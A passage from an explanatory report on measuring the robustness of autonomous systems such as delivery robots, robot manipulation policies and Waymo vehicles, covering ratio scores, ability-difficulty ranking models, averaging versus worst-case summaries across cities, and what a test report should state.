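Scores can still be compared across systems of different sizes, because a ratio has no units. A van that falls from 200 parcels an hour to 160 and a robot that falls from ten to eight have both kept 80 per cent of their delivery rate. Comparing their robustness this way is fair if both had the same task and faced the same disruption at the same severity, and if the tester used the same kind of baseline and the same window.

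*Measuring robustness and resilience against counters on autonomous platforms* (Sierchio, Bookman and colleagues, 2021) uses one set of metrics to measure the effects of deceptive attacks on target tracking, autonomous control and automatic target recognition. Using common formulas saves work and makes results easier to read, but equal scores on different tasks need not be equally good. A tracker that keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy may still be able to follow a ship, while a recognition system that mistakes one ship in five may be too dangerous to use.

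Testers can also let the surroundings vary, as long as they vary in the same way for both systems. *RoboArena* (2025) lets each laboratory choose its own tasks and scenes. An evaluator compares two policies without knowing which is which, and the organisers combine many such comparisons into a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues, who use a similar method, report that 612 comparisons produced a ranking closer to an exhaustive reference than a conventional test at one site did. This is good evidence for shared benchmarks that cover many places.

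A ranking of this kind doesn't show whether the top system is good enough. Among the five policies that Nguyen and colleagues tested without task-specific training, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score in all six categories of task, yet it completed only 6 to 13 per cent of the tasks in each. Systems succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts at tasks that people rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4 per cent at tasks rated 9 or 10. A laboratory could therefore report a high success rate for a mediocre system by choosing easy tasks.

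To correct for this, Nguyen and colleagues estimate an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A policy succeeds 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one unit above a task's difficulty, and 27 per cent of the time when it is one unit below. Measuring ability and difficulty on the same scale makes results from easy and hard tasks comparable, but it assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every policy. That assumption fails for the drawer and the marker. The drawer was easy for LingBot and the marker was impossible, while MolmoAct2 had the opposite result, so no pair of difficulties could fit both policies.

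### Combining results from several places

Anyone who tests a system in several places has to decide how to summarise the results, usually as an average, the worst result or a full profile with a separate score for each condition. The table shows robots A and B again, in one city where rain accounts for nine in ten disrupted hours and another where navigation failures account for the same share.

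| Summary | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy city | 15% | 29% |
| City with navigation failures | 55% | 21% |
| Average of the two cities | 35% | 25% |
| Worst city | 55% | 29% |

B scores better both on average and in the worst case, but it would be the wrong choice for an operator who works only in the rainy city.

An average across places suits an owner who will run the system in all of them, provided each place is weighted by how much the system will be used there. Waymo's combined crash figures weight each city by its miles, and by June 2026 Phoenix had 34 per cent of the total and Atlanta 3 per cent. A poor result in Atlanta would hardly change the overall figure, though it would matter most to Atlanta's residents. An average can also improve when the company adds vehicles where driving is easy, even if the system is no better. Some places may also be missing from the average.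 In 2025, Waymo's combined figures left out Atlanta and Mountain View because the cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025).

The worst result across sites is more useful to a regulator, or to anyone who needs a minimum level of service everywhere. However, it rewards testing in fewer places, since each new site can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. It also depends on chance. If a robot has an 80 per cent chance of success in every trial and is tested 25 times at each of ten identical sites, the lowest success rate will typically be about 68 per cent. A tester who reports the worst result should therefore give the number of trials at that site and test there again.

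The full profile takes up more space, but readers can weight each loss by how often that disruption occurs in their own city. An operator in a third city, where rain makes up 70 per cent of the disrupted hours, could calculate a weighted loss of 25 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B without running a new test. This works only if each loss is the same in the new city as in the old one. A may lose far more in rain on steep cobbles than the 10 per cent it lost on flat pavement. The operator could check this with a few trials in the new city under the conditions that matter most, which would be cheaper than a complete set of tests.

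### What a report should state

The table lists what someone else would need to use a score or repeat the test, with made-up entries for a delivery robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Six-wheeled robot, software version 4.2 |
| Task and performance measure | Undamaged parcels delivered per hour |
| Disruptions and severity | One, two or three motors without power |
| Frequency | Three motor faults per 1,000 hours in the fleet's records |
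| Surroundings | Flat campus paths, dry weather, daylight |
| Help and fallback | Technician ten minutes away; the robot stops at the edge of the path |
| Baseline | Same routes without the fault, on the same days |
| Window and recovery rule | From the fault to the end of an eight-hour shift; recovered after 30 minutes at 90 per cent of the baseline |
| Results | Loss and recovery time at each severity, with the spread over 30 runs |
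| Failures and exclusions | Four runs never recovered; two stopped early for safety |
| Weights | None; or, if there is an average, the share given to each condition |

Existing guidance for crash studies covers some of this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes RAVE, a checklist under which researchers should match the crashes they count to the miles they count, and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the operational design domain. A crash rate that includes motorway crashes but only city-street miles, for example, would be too high.

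The choices recorded in the row on failures and exclusions can change a result considerably. Nguyen and colleagues stopped GR00T's test on the microwave task after nine of 25 trials, and LingBot's test on the YAM's drawer after one, because continuing was unsafe. They counted the missing trials as failures. That is a reasonable penalty for unsafe behaviour, but it means LingBot's zero for the drawer is based on only one actual trial, while another policy's zero may be based on 25. They mark both cases in their results, so readers can recalculate the averages without them.

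How long a score stays valid also depends on the software version. Jang's model includes a separate term for each version of Waymo's software, because any release may raise or lower the crash rate. After a major update, a score may not apply, even to the same task in the same place, until someone repeats at least part of the test.
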